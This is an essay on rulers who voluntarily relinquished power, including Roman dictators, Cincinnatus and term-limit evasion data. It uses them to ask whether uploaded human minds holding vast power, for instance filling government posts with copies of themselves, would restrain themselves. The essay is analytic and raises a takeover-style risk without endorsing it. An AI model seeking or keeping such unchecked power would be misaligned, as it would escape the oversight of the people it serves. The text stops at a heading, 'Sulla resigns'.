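# Rulers who gave up power voluntarily, and what they tell us about uploaded humans

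## What counts as giving up power, and why uploads raise the question

Relinquishment means giving up power when the holder could probably have kept it and knew it. Recorded cases span more than two thousand years. Roman dictators laid down emergency command, George Washington went home to his farm, monarchs abdicated, and presidents left after losing a vote. Historians and political scientists study these cases mainly to learn why power changes hands peacefully in some places and not in others. The cases also bear on a newer argument about what a human mind would do if it ran on a computer and held more power than any king has had.

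### Uploads

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a human mind running on a computer, made by copying the working structure of a particular brain. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) described the procedure in *If Uploads Come First*. Researchers would learn how each small unit of a brain (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes when its neighbours act on it. They would then take one person's brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. Speed and copying could make an uploaded person very powerful. In Hanson's illustration, an upload runs about 260 times faster than a biological human, so it fits more than eight months of thought into a day. Copies need no childhood or training, so their number depends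 mostly on money, hardware and whether anyone stops the copying. According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, one uploaded brain could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. An uploaded ruler could then fill government posts with copies of herself.

Nobody is close to uploading a human. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the latest full survey of the field, found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in the same detail was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous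 system. A working mind requires more than a map. The startup Eon Systems claimed in March 2026 to have uploaded a fly, but its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The virtual fly walked using separate software trained to imitate walking flies. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington then got a worm's wiring to drive a fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is right. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, still wrote in September that "we have not uploaded flies". For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a guess of a few decades.

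### The inference from rulers to uploads

The argument that makes old rulers relevant to uploads is short:

1. Some humans gave up great power that they could have kept.
2. Uploads would be human minds.
3. So some uploads with great power might limit it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, has argued from Washington's example in particular.

The conclusion is hard to deny if it means only that restraint is possible, and a single good case would support it. But anyone deciding whether to trust an upload with power would want to know how likely restraint is, and in what conditions, and the two premises don't settle that. The inference also needs another premise, that whatever led the humans to give up power would still affect the upload. A king who retires because he is ill and worn out has given up power, but we can learn little from his example about a mind that never falls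 ill. If he retires because he thinks no one should rule for life, his example is more relevant, since a copy of his brain would presumably hold the same opinion, at least at first.

Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a model trained on Washington's letters could write a fine resignation, but that wouldn't show whether the model would give anything up.

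Even a real emulation could be a poor copy of the original person. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* treats a model as generic, not as an upload, unless it carries the memories or synaptic strengths of a specific individual. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and that most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Hanson expected that models which got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would likely go mad. A smaller error might be worse here because it would be harder to spot. The copy could have all the original's memories and intelligence but slightly less of whatever made the original willing to give up power.

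Still, it makes sense to grant premise 2 and assume a perfect copy, because if the inference fails for perfect copies, it is unlikely to hold for imperfect ones.

### Three tests

Rulers leave office for various reasons, and many departures are not evidence of restraint. A departure counts as relinquishment if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

A ruler's departure counts as giving up power only if the ruler could have stayed. Richard Nixon's resignation in August 1974 doesn't meet this test, because he had already lost the votes he needed to survive a trial in the Senate. No ruler is certain of keeping power, so a historian has to estimate the chance from such things as the loyalty of the army, the strength of rivals and what happened to earlier rulers who overstayed.

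Whether stepping down shows restraint depends on whether the ruler believed he could stay. A president who flees on a false report that the garrison has mutinied could have stayed, but his flight shows only fear. A ruler who steps down believing himself secure, when a plot against him is days from success, has shown as much restraint as anyone, even though he could not have stayed. If character were the only concern, we could ask only what the ruler believed. Whether he could in fact have stayed still matters because beliefs are hard to recover centuries later, and a ruler about to fall has every reason to claim afterwards that he chose to go.

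A ruler can formally leave office but keep residual power, meaning influence through a party, an army, a successor or another office. Vladimir Putin gave up only a title when he left the Russian presidency in 2008. He had reached the limit on consecutive terms, so he became prime minister under a president he had backed, then took the presidency again in 2012. Nearly every former ruler keeps some influence, if only through reputation, so giving up power can't require losing all influence. A reasonable test is whether the former ruler could still get his way when his successor objected.

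### Four forms of departure

Some rulers return emergency power. A state in danger gives one person extraordinary command for a task or a fixed term, and that person hands it back when the task is over. Others hold office lawfully and could seek another term, but decline to. Monarchs and autocrats who abdicate leave an office they would otherwise have held until death. An incumbent who loses an election may concede, accepting the defeat and transferring the office.

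These cases differ in what the ruler would have had to do to stay. A monarch need do nothing, and a popular president only has to run again. Someone holding emergency power must let a deadline pass or invent a reason why the danger continues, and people will notice. A president who loses an election has to defy a published count, and then judges, officials and soldiers must each decide whether to go along. Doing nothing therefore tends to keep a monarch in power and to remove a president who has lost an election.

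For that reason, abdication looks like the most telling of the four, but it also raises the most doubt about whether the ruler really gave up power, since a monarch often hands the crown to a son or daughter and may go on giving advice that is hard to refuse. A concession passes power to an opponent, so the loss is usually real, but a historian has to establish whether the incumbent had any chance of refusing.

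### Giving up power and using it kindly

A ruler can be good without giving up power, and the disposition to give it up is evidently not the same as mercy. Marcus Aurelius, who has a high reputation as a Roman emperor, kept the office until he died and left it to his son Commodus. More than two centuries earlier, Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone was allowed to kill, and later resigned the dictatorship.

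The distinction is easy to lose with uploads because so much of the hope for them is that they will be generous. The Scientific American article supposes that uploads could end up with all the income, in which case biological humans would die out unless the uploads chose to support them. An upload who paid that support would be behaving well, but everyone else would still depend on that upload continuing to pay and on every later copy agreeing to. Giving up power would mean ensuring that the upload could no longer cut off the payments.

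A ruler who cares about his subjects and thinks badly of his likely successors has a respectable reason to stay in power, and he may be right. But a record of benevolent rule, however long, is not evidence for premise 1.

### When a self-interested ruler would leave

A departure can pass all three tests and still owe nothing to restraint, because leaving is sometimes simply the better bet. A basic decision rule makes this precise. Let p be the chance that a ruler who tries to hold on succeeds. Let S be the value to the ruler of staying in power, O the value of overthrow (usually a large negative number, since it may mean prison or death), and R the value of retirement. A ruler who cares only about his own interests leaves when

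R > p × S + (1 − p) × O

The right-hand side is the average result of trying to stay, with success and failure each weighted by how likely it is.

Suppose the ruler values staying in power at 100, retirement at 80 and overthrow at −200. The units are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between these values matter. If p, his chance of staying in power if he tries, is 0.9, then trying is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70. Retirement is worth 80, so he leaves, even though he prefers ruling and would probably have kept his office.

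The answer depends on both p and R. The break-even value of p is (R − O) / (S − O), here 280/300, or about 0.93. At p = 0.95, trying to stay is worth 85, more than the 80 from retiring, so the same man with the same tastes remains in office. If retirement might end in prison, R is a good deal less than 80.

The rule is crude, at least in treating the decision as one made only once. A real ruler can stay this year and reconsider next year. If a safe exit will still be open later, staying is somewhat more attractive than the rule implies.

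The ruler at p = 0.9 could probably have stayed, may have known the odds exactly, and may have kept no influence afterwards. He really did give up power. But a selfish ruler and a restrained one would both have left in his position, so an observer can't tell from his departure which he was.

A departure is stronger evidence of restraint when the rule predicts that a selfish ruler would stay. If p rises to 0.99, trying to stay is worth 97, so a ruler who retires for 80 passes up an expected gain. Suppose, for illustration, that selfish rulers in that position leave one time in twenty, through misjudgement or whim, and restrained rulers leave half the time. Seeing a ruler leave then makes the odds that he was restrained ten times higher. Such departures are the strongest evidence of restraint that history can offer, and premise 1 needs them if it is to support any conclusion about uploads.

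Nobody can observe R, so a determined sceptic can explain any surprising departure by saying that the ruler must have loved his garden and setting R at 98. The rule would then fit every case and so explain nothing. The values have to come from evidence other than the departure, such as how earlier rulers fared in retirement, the state of the ruler's health, who commanded the troops, and what he wrote to friends before he had any reason to pose. Sometimes that evidence will show that he did love his garden, and his departure then counts as self-interested under the rule. But a fondness for private life is also part of a person's character, so a faithful copy of his brain would start out with it.

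## How often rulers leave when they could stay

Ideally, we would identify every ruler who knew he could keep power and count how many left. Nobody has that number, because nobody records which rulers could have stayed. Political scientists have instead counted how leaders left office and, more recently, what presidents did when their last permitted term ran out. The counts of exits cover nearly every country but show little about whether leaders chose to go. The term-limit counts cover far fewer rulers, but each of those rulers had to either leave or act to stay.

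### Leaders since 1875

The standard list of modern rulers is Archigos, a dataset that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza (2009) describe in *Introducing Archigos*. It covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and contains 3,025 spells in office, so a leader who lost power and regained it appears twice. Archigos lists the person who actually ruled, which is normally the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state. Rafael Trujillo did not hold the presidency of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, but he ran the country throughout, so Archigos doesn't count his leaving the presidency as an exit. This rule excludes the most blatant cases of rulers who gave up office but kept power. It also excludes most recent European monarchs, who reign without governing.

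Each exit gets a code for how the leader left. A regular exit follows the country's rules and conventions. An irregular exit breaks them, usually by force or the threat of it, as in a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Removal by another state means direct intervention, such as an invasion, so Salvador Allende's overthrow by Chilean soldiers counted as irregular whatever part foreigners had in planning it. The remaining leaders died in office or retired because they were ill.

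| How the spell ended | Spells | Share of completed spells |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,955 | 68.5% |
| Irregular exit | 577 | 20.2% |
| Natural death | 184 | 6.4% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 2.5% |
| Retirement through ill health | 60 | 2.1% |
| Suicide | 5 | 0.2% |

These shares leave out 169 leaders who were still in office when the data ended and three whose exit is unknown.

Two-thirds of the rulers are in the top row, regular exits, but not all of them gave up power voluntarily. The category includes term limits and election defeats as well as voluntary retirement. A dictator who retires at the height of his strength gets the same code as a prime minister whose coalition partner quits. Nixon's forced resignation also fits the definition. A few rulers who did have a choice may be in other rows. Some of the 60 who retired through ill health could presumably have stayed in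 office, as many ailing rulers have.

Many of the 1,955 also had little power to give up. The median spell in office lasted 729 days, while one in twenty lasted less than three weeks and one in twenty more than 16 years. A caretaker who governed for a month and left on schedule counts as much as a strongman who left after three decades.

Leaders who left by the rules are also not a fair sample of rulers. Goemans and colleagues found that a leader who took power irregularly was over three times more likely to lose it irregularly, so those who left by the rules were disproportionately those who had arrived by them. Their record is a poor guide to what someone would do after seizing power, or after acquiring it in a way the rules didn't cover.

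A more serious problem is that Archigos counts departures, but calculating how often rulers give up power also requires counting the times they could have left. A king who could have abdicated at any time in thirty years, but never did, appears as one natural death. Dividing exits by years of rule would give a yearly rate of leaving, but in most of those years the ruler made no observable decision.

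### What Licht's data add

*Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) distinguishes between kinds of legal exit. Licht argues that the leading data concentrate on violent and dramatic removals and so give an incomplete picture of how leaders rise and fall. Her dataset's two main variables are Means, which records how a leader left, and Successor, which records how the new leader was politically related to the old one, so that researchers can tell an heir from a challenger. The dataset also covers political pressure on the leader and marks apolitical figures, such as interim and technocratic heads of government.

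Her website for the data, *Regular Turnover Details*, gives an example of why this matters. Suppose a leader leaves office in a year when the constitution requires it, everyone has long known who the successor will be, and foreign governments are pressing the leader to go. A researcher who knows only about the pressure and the exit might conclude, without good grounds, that the pressure worked.

The same details help with the question of restraint. A researcher can exclude caretakers, then use signs of political pressure to help judge whether a leader could have stayed. The successor's identity helps show how much power the leader kept, since a hand-picked heir is usually easier to influence than a rival. The two variables can't settle how to classify a president who left because the constitution required it. Presidents quite often get constitutions changed, so he might have been able to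 stay, though an analyst could reasonably classify him as having had no choice.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, describe term limits as precommitments, by which a country restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader later. Limits also make restraint easier to study, because a president who wants to stay past one has to act before a known date and mostly in public, and anyone can count his terms to see whether he has broken the rule. Where there is no limit, a popular president can stay by running again, which doesn't show whether he would have made a greater effort to keep power.

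In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) made the fullest survey of what presidents do when their last permitted term is ending. They covered every country whose constitution limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, except some very small states and a few with unusual arrangements. Up to August 2018, they found 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's last permitted term was due to end. They then wrote a memo on each country, using news reports and scholarship to establish whether the president had tried to stay, how, and with what result.

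The 234 incumbents in the paper's abstract are counted by term expiry date. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia therefore appears twice, once for the 2006 limit, which he extended, and once for the 2010 limit, which he failed to extend.

Versteeg and colleagues counted 60 attempts to evade term limits, of which 40 succeeded. They report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, and about half once the strongest democracies are excluded. But 60 attempts among the 234 presidents on their list is 26%. A denominator of about 180 would give a third, perhaps because some presidents died or fell before their final term was up, but that is a guess. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit someone other than the incumbent, as when an outgoing Turkish president changed the limits to suit Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Without those six, the share is 23%. Roughly a quarter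 to a third of presidents therefore tried to stay, depending on who is counted.

No president in the survey simply ignored the constitution, though Versteeg and colleagues note that an earlier survey found nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993. Recent presidents used five methods, and each attempt is shown here under its main method.

| Strategy | How it works | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
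| Amendment | Change the constitution to remove or loosen the limit | 40 | 25 |
| Courts | Get judges to interpret the limit away | 6 | 5 |
| Faithful agent | Install a successor and govern through him | 6 | 2 |
| Blank slate | Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Delay | Postpone the election, citing instability | 3 | 3 |
| All strategies | | 60 | 40 |

Nine of the attempts combined more than one strategy, and all nine worked.

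Omar al-Bashir of Sudan stayed in power for thirty years, helped by new constitutions that restarted the count of his terms. He took power in a coup in 1989. The constitutions of 1998 and 2005 each allowed a president two five-year terms, and neither counted his earlier years in office. The first elections under the 2005 constitution were not held until 2010, so when he fell in 2019, only nine years counted toward the ten-year limit.

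The faithful agent method did worst, failing in four of six cases. A president who uses it gives up the office but tries to keep the power, which works only if the successor keeps obeying. Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev. The failures suggest that handing over a title can be riskier than it looks, and that some rulers lost control they meant to keep. In those cases power really did change hands, but the departure is not evidence that the ruler showed restraint.

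Sixteen presidents or their parties proposed amendments to abolish term limits, and by Versteeg and colleagues' count all sixteen succeeded. Fifteen proposed to add a term, and eleven of them failed. Malawi's president tried abolition first and an extra term second, and lost both times, so he presumably counts in the second group. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents go straight for abolition and the less secure ask for less, which seems likelier than voters and legislators preferring the bigger change. The success rates therefore reflect who chose each method at least as much as how well the method works.

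Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts, which shows that winning an election doesn't guarantee that a leader will leave on time. But elected leaders presumably also made up most of those who left without trying to stay, so the figure can't show whether they are more or less inclined to stay than former coup leaders.

### What stopped those who failed

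Popular resistance defeated twelve of the fifteen failed amendments. The president's own party turned against him in Zambia and Nigeria, and a court stopped the amendment in Colombia.

In 2017, President Horacio Cartes of Paraguay sought a constitutional amendment that would let presidents run again. His party had majorities in both chambers, and two former presidents from other parties, who also wanted to run again, supported him. The Senate passed the amendment. Thousands of people then protested, some of them burned the part of the Congress building where the Senate met, and the Catholic Church opposed the change. Cartes first announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run.

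Malawi's resistance was less violent. Bakili Muluzi bribed politicians and used his party's youth militia to intimidate opponents, and in July 2002 his bill to abolish the presidential term limit fell only three votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Eight members of his own party had campaigned against it. By the time he proposed a second bill, which would have allowed just one more term, students, churches and foreign donors had organised against him, as had businessmen who hoped to win more government contracts under a new president. That bill never got out of committee.

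Versteeg and colleagues offer two reasons why presidents misjudge their chances so badly. People living under a repressive government often hide what they think of it, so the president hears that he is more popular than he is. An amendment then gives his hidden opponents something to oppose at the same time, and groups that disagree about nearly everything else can agree that he should leave when his term ends.

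Courts rarely stop presidents from staying past their term limits. In 30% of the successful attempts to stay, courts helped the president by ruling that the limit did not apply or that earlier terms did not count. A president who has been in office for years has often appointed many of the judges.

The Colombian exception is famous because there are almost no others. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a referendum on a third term for Uribe. It found procedural defects by seven votes to two. It also held, by five to four, that so large a change would amount to replacing the constitution, which only a constituent assembly could do. Uribe left office even though some reports put his approval at 90%.

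Niger's court had ruled against its president a few months earlier, but Mamadou Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed new ones, governed by decree and held his referendum anyway. He won it with a reported 90% of the vote. Soldiers removed him in February 2010.

Both courts ruled against a sitting president who wanted more time, so the comparison nearly isolates the president's response. It is imperfect because Colombian institutions were much stronger, and Uribe may have doubted that he could defy them. Even so, his acceptance of the ruling may show more restraint than many departures by presidents who never tried to stay, and the count of attempts doesn't capture this.

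Protests often stop a ruler from extending his term, though they seldom overthrow one. In the Archigos data, Goemans and colleagues recorded who or what forced the leader out in 501 removals. The country's own military accounted for 260 of these and popular protest for 31. Protest probably works better against extensions because they need votes and signatures from people who can still change their minds. A legislator who sees a crowd outside can withhold his vote at much less risk than an officer takes in joining a coup.

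### Why not trying is weak evidence of restraint

If between a quarter and a third of presidents tried to stay, two-thirds to three-quarters did not. Restraint can explain at most that share, because those who didn't try include presidents who wanted to stay but thought they would lose.

Jerry Rawlings of Ghana has admitted that he wanted to stay on but never pursued it because he knew it would not succeed. Versteeg and colleagues rightly don't count this as an attempt, since they look for concrete steps such as a bill or a court case. They also don't count Brazil's president Lula da Silva, who dismissed the idea when supporters proposed a third term for him, so their data doesn't distinguish him from Rawlings.

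Barack Obama's departure in 2017 is even less informative. Three-quarters of the states would have had to approve an amendment to let him run again. He may have been content to go, but he would have had to leave that day even if he had wanted a third term.

The earlier decision rule illustrates how much difference this could make. Suppose, as before, that a president values staying at 100 and retirement at 80. A president who fails to extend his term usually fares better than one who is overthrown, so suppose failure leads to an embarrassed retirement worth 60. A selfish president then tries only if his chance of success is greater than (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or one half. If his chance is lower, he leaves quietly, and observers can't distinguish him from a president with scruples.

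Now let t be the share of presidents who tried and x the share who stayed out only because they expected to fail. Assume that everyone who tried thought he had a fair chance. Among the presidents who thought they could stay, the share who chose not to try is

(1 − t − x) / (1 − x)

If t is 0.3 and x is zero, the share of rulers who leave when they could stay is 70%. It falls to 50% if x is 0.4, and to 25% if x is 0.6. Nobody knows x, but it is probably large in the strongest democracies, where extending a term is nearly impossible and hardly anyone tries. Without those countries, t rises to about 0.5, and even an x of 0.25 lowers the share to a third. Some of that third will have left because they preferred retirement.

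But rulers who expect to fail can't always be separated from those who don't want to stay. A president who has spent his life in a country where every president leaves on time may never consider staying, and so never estimate his chances of succeeding. It would be arbitrary to count him as either a frustrated autocrat or a model of restraint. The data can't show which description is right, and he might not know either.

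Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania is a better example of restraint than most. He was an authoritarian president, members of his party petitioned to remove the presidential term limit, and he had said that he wasn't afraid to change the constitution. Yet he stepped aside in 2019. He may or may not have been able to remove the limit, but he seems to have had more reason than Rawlings to think he could. A ruler's public reluctance to stay is weak evidence of restraint on its own. Paul Kagame of Rwanda said that the country did not need an eternal leader, while accepting an amendment that could keep him in office until 2034.

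### Rulers whom the counts miss

The survey probably overstates how often powerful rulers leave on time, because it counts rulers only when they reach a term limit. A country that respects a two-term limit adds another departure every few years, while a president who abolishes the limit is never counted again. Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan had his one-term limit changed in 2003 to allow him two more terms, then had the limit removed in 2016, so he can keep ruling without being counted again as someone who should have left. The survey also leaves out absolute monarchs and dictators who have no term limit to evade. Their restraint would be the most informative, since so little stands in their way.

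Rates also depend on the period. Carbone and Pellegata, who built a dataset of leadership changes in all 54 African countries from 1960 to 2015, describe a politics that long revolved around personal rulers who either overstayed or soon fell to coups. The multiparty reforms of the 1990s were meant to change that. Most African presidents after 2000 faced elections, opposition parties and a written term limit, so a rate from those years can't be assumed to hold for the generation before.

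Evasion has continued since the survey closed. Xi Jinping, whom Versteeg and colleagues left out because his second term had not yet expired, began a third in 2023. In El Salvador, judges appointed by Nayib Bukele's allies cleared the way for his second consecutive term, and in July 2025 the legislature amended the constitution to allow indefinite re-election. Togo adopted a new constitution that moved executive power from the president to a head of government with no term limit, a change close to the "blank slate" strategy. Faure Gnassingbé, already president for twenty years, took the new post in May 2025. These three cases can't show whether presidents now try to evade term limits more often than they did before 2018.

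Roman emperors and the kings of medieval and early modern Europe are even harder to compare with presidents. They held office for life, so there was no set date when they had to decide whether to leave, and the natural denominator is all reigns. Diocletian, who retired in 305, is remembered for it partly because so few emperors did the same. A count of abdications would not be enough, because a list of reigns does not distinguish free abdications from those made under threat. A count of violent deaths, which were common among the emperors, would show how dangerous the throne was but not how many rulers could have left it safely. Roman dictators had a fixed term, so in this respect they are closer to modern presidents than to emperors.

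The rates that can be calculated are these.

| Type of ruler | Cases | Rate | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective national leaders, 1875–2004 | 2,853 completed spells | 68.5% left by the rules | Includes lost elections, term limits and forced resignations |
| Presidents at a term limit, 2000–2018 | 234 expiry dates | About 67–77% did not try to stay | Includes those who expected to fail |
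| Presidents at a term limit, without the strongest democracies | A subset of the 234 | About 50% did not try to stay | Same, and leaders with no limit are missing |
| Presidents or allies who attempted evasion | 60 attempts | 67% succeeded | Those with good odds were likelier to try |

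## Cincinnatus and the Roman dictators

For about three centuries the Roman Republic gave emergency command to one man at a time, and as far as anyone can tell, none of them tried to keep it for good. The best known is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, whom George Washington later imitated. In 458 BC he supposedly left his plough, rescued a trapped army and was a private citizen again in just over two weeks. Most other dictators also left when the job was done, though later Romans admired Cincinnatus as an unusually good man.

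### The two dictatorships of Cincinnatus

*Ab urbe condita* (Livy, 1912, in English translation) gives the classic version, written more than four centuries after the events. Each year the Romans elected two consuls to govern and to command the armies. One consul, Lucius Minucius, stayed timidly inside his camp until a neighbouring people, the Aequi, surrounded it. Five horsemen got out before the ring closed and took the news to Rome. The other consul seemed unequal to the crisis, so the Romans agreed on a dictator, which then meant an official with temporary emergency command. Envoys from the Senate, which advised the magistrates, found Cincinnatus ploughing or digging a ditch on his four acres across the Tiber. He sent his wife for his toga, wiped off the dust and sweat, and put it on. The envoys then told him that he was dictator.

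According to *Ab urbe condita*, he set about raising an army in a single day by closing the shops, forbidding all public and private business, and ordering every man of military age to appear armed before sunset with five days' food. He beat the Aequi and made them walk in their shirts under a yoke of spears. As Livy tells it, he was nearly as hard on the Romans he had saved, giving them none of the plunder and all of it to his own troops. He also told Minucius to serve as a staff officer until he learned to behave like a consul, and Minucius gave up the consulship.

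Cincinnatus resigned on the sixteenth day of a six-month term. Livy says he would have resigned sooner if not for the trial of Marcus Volscius, who had accused Cincinnatus's son in a case that ended with the son leaving Rome. *Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the charge against Volscius as perjury. The tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them, would have obstructed the trial if they had not feared the dictator. Volscius lost and went into exile. So even in Livy's flattering account, Cincinnatus kept supreme power for longer than the war required, and a family enemy suffered as a result.

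Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian of Livy's time, has Cincinnatus complain that his appointment as dictator would ruin his crop and leave everyone hungry. He tells almost the same story about Cincinnatus's consulship two years earlier, with envoys, a plough and a worry about the field. When the Senate wanted to keep him as consul for another year, Cincinnatus refused because he had criticised the tribunes for staying in office and would not do the same. If that happened, it is better evidence of principle than his resigning the dictatorship after sixteen days, because he turned down an office he was being urged to keep and gave his reason.

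In 439 BC, when he was about eighty, Cincinnatus became dictator again, this time to deal with a Roman citizen. During a famine, a rich man called Spurius Maelius had bought grain in Etruria and was giving it away. Dionysius, in the twelfth book of his *Roman Antiquities*, treats this as an attempt to become tyrant, and Livy agrees that Maelius dreamed of being king. The official in charge of the grain supply, who had been less successful than Maelius at providing grain, reported weapons and secret meetings at Maelius's house. Citizens could appeal against a consul's punishments, so a consul asked for a dictator, whom the laws did not restrain. According to Dionysius, the dictator kept the senators in their meeting house until sunset so that Maelius would hear nothing.

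Cincinnatus's deputy, Gaius Servilius Ahala, went to summon Maelius to trial. Maelius backed into the crowd, begged for help and fled, and Ahala killed him. In Livy, Cincinnatus congratulates Ahala, then tells the people that the killing was lawful even if Maelius was innocent of treason, because he had disobeyed a dictator's summons. *Cincinnatus* (Wasson, 2017) quotes Cicero, who went further and said that Ahala acted on Cincinnatus's orders. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, whose account Ellopos reproduces, found it hard to believe that Maelius, who had not even been a tribune, seriously hoped to be king. He also called Cincinnatus's appointment an open violation of laws that the Romans had sworn to keep. Cincinnatus resigned after 21 days.

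Much of this may never have happened. According to the same encyclopedia entry, some historians think the whole campaign of 458 BC is fiction because it is too much like two later ones. Another Quinctius Cincinnatus won a victory in 380 BC, and in 217 BC Fabius rescued another commander called Minucius. Wasson notes that the Aequi, supposedly crushed, returned in 457 and 455. Even Cicero qualified the plough story with "if we are to believe". Cincinnatus is therefore nearly useless as an example of restraint, though the legend is good evidence of how later Romans thought a dictator should behave.

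### How the office worked

Wilson's *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship* counts at least 85 uses of the dictatorship, against threats ranging from invasions and conspiracies to the anger of the gods. About 70 men held the office. Devereaux's *The Roman Dictatorship* notes that none of them seized the state or took part in a major violent revolt. Cincinnatus's first term was unusually short, but dictators normally gave up the office as he did.

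When Rome faced a problem that the ordinary magistrates could not handle, usually a war, the Senate would advise the consuls to name a dictator. Sometimes the problem was that both consuls were away and somebody had to hold the elections. The consuls almost always agreed, but in 431 BC they held out until the tribunes made them give way. A consul could choose anyone except himself, and most chose a former consul. In 249 BC Publius Claudius Pulcher, furious that the Senate had told him to appoint a dictator, named one of his own freed slaves, who had to abdicate.

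Each dictator was appointed for a specific task. The formula "for the business to be done" normally meant a military campaign. Other formulas covered holding elections, suppressing sedition or driving a ritual nail into the temple of Jupiter. A dictator had almost complete power over his task and much less outside it. Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator in 216 BC to enrol new senators, because so many had died fighting Hannibal at Cannae. He said he did not think he had the authority to remove existing senators.

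A dictator was supposed to step down when he had finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. The other magistrates stayed in office throughout. He outranked them but still needed their cooperation, and he could make a law only if an assembly voted for it.

Vervaet (2018) explains in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship* that a consul's power ended automatically with his year, but a dictator kept his office until he formally abdicated, even if his six months were over. In strict law this made him much like a monarch, though Romans considered it an abuse to stay once the task was finished. Dictators went on resigning for three centuries, so the legal deadline can't be the main reason they left.

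### Why dictators resigned

Devereaux argues that the dictators gave up power mostly because they had no means of keeping it. The army was a citizen militia, so the soldiers were also voters, and a dictator who wanted to rule through them would have had to persuade them to abolish their own assemblies. The six-month term was too short to win the personal loyalty that might have persuaded them. The other magistrates would have stopped cooperating with a dictator who announced he was staying, and by the third century BC the tribunes had wide powers to obstruct him.

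Vervaet notes that former dictators could also be prosecuted. That presumably discouraged abuses, but it could give a dictator who expected a trial a reason not to leave office.

Leaving early also helped an ambitious man's career, because solving the crisis quickly and resigning publicly improved his reputation more than a few extra months in office would have. Manius Valerius, dictator in 494 BC, defeated Rome's enemies and then urged the Senate to compromise with the common people, who were in revolt. When the Senate refused, he resigned, and the people cheered him.

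The greatest honour a commander could receive was a triumph, a victory procession through the city. The Senate decreed one for Cincinnatus, so his fellow aristocrats controlled the reward. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* counts 47 triumphs in the official Roman list between 367 and 291 BC. Eight went to dictators, although one of the eight is doubtful. Further offices also depended on other people. The patricians, Rome's hereditary nobility, rewarded Lucius Furius Camillus with a consulship after he held elections as dictator in 350 BC and restored their monopoly of that office. Some men were dictator more than once, which they could hardly have expected if they had been difficult to remove the first time.

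The earlier decision rule shows how strong these pressures were. Suppose a dictator valued being king at 1,000, an honoured return to private life at 100 and a failed coup at −200. He should try to seize power only if his chance of success is better than (100 + 200) / (1,000 + 200), or one in four. With a militia for an army and the other magistrates against him, his chance was probably far lower, so even a selfish man who valued being king ten times as much as an honoured retirement would have resigned.

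Several dictators of the 350s BC look self-serving because they tried to get around a law that reserved one consulship for plebeians, citizens outside the patrician nobility. Gaius Julius became dictator in 352 because of a rumoured Etruscan war. The rumour proved groundless, but he stayed in office long enough to try to get two patricians elected consul. The next year Marcus Fabius Ambustus became dictator specifically to stop the law from being observed. Both failed, and although they had misused the office to help their own side, neither tried to keep it.

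### How far the record can be trusted

Zero attempts in 85 dictatorships is impressive, but the evidence for the early ones is weak. Timothy Cornell, whose work Key to Umbria summarises, considers many dictatorships before the reforms of 367 BC extremely uncertain. An earlier Camillus was supposedly dictator five times, and Cornell thinks only the first has a serious claim to be historical. He puts more trust in the record after 366, though ancient scholars invented four "dictator years" in that period, in which a dictator was said to have ruled without consuls.

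Counts by Stephen Oakley and Wilson give 38 dictatorships for 363–300 BC and 24 for the next century, a total of 62 for the better-documented period. None of these 62 dictators tried to seize power, but the true rate of attempts could still have been almost 5% per dictatorship. At that rate, a run of 62 without an attempt would happen by luck about one time in twenty. For all 85 dictatorships, the equivalent rate is about 3.5%. Both calculations assume that the cases were independent. They weren't, because some men served more than once and all of them knew what earlier dictators had done.

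Many of these men also had little power to give up. Only one of the 12 dictators recorded between 300 and 220 BC is known to have commanded an army in the role. A dictator who presided over an election and then went home did his duty, but he had no real chance to keep power. Only the military dictators matter here, and there were far fewer than 85 of them.

### Sulla resigns

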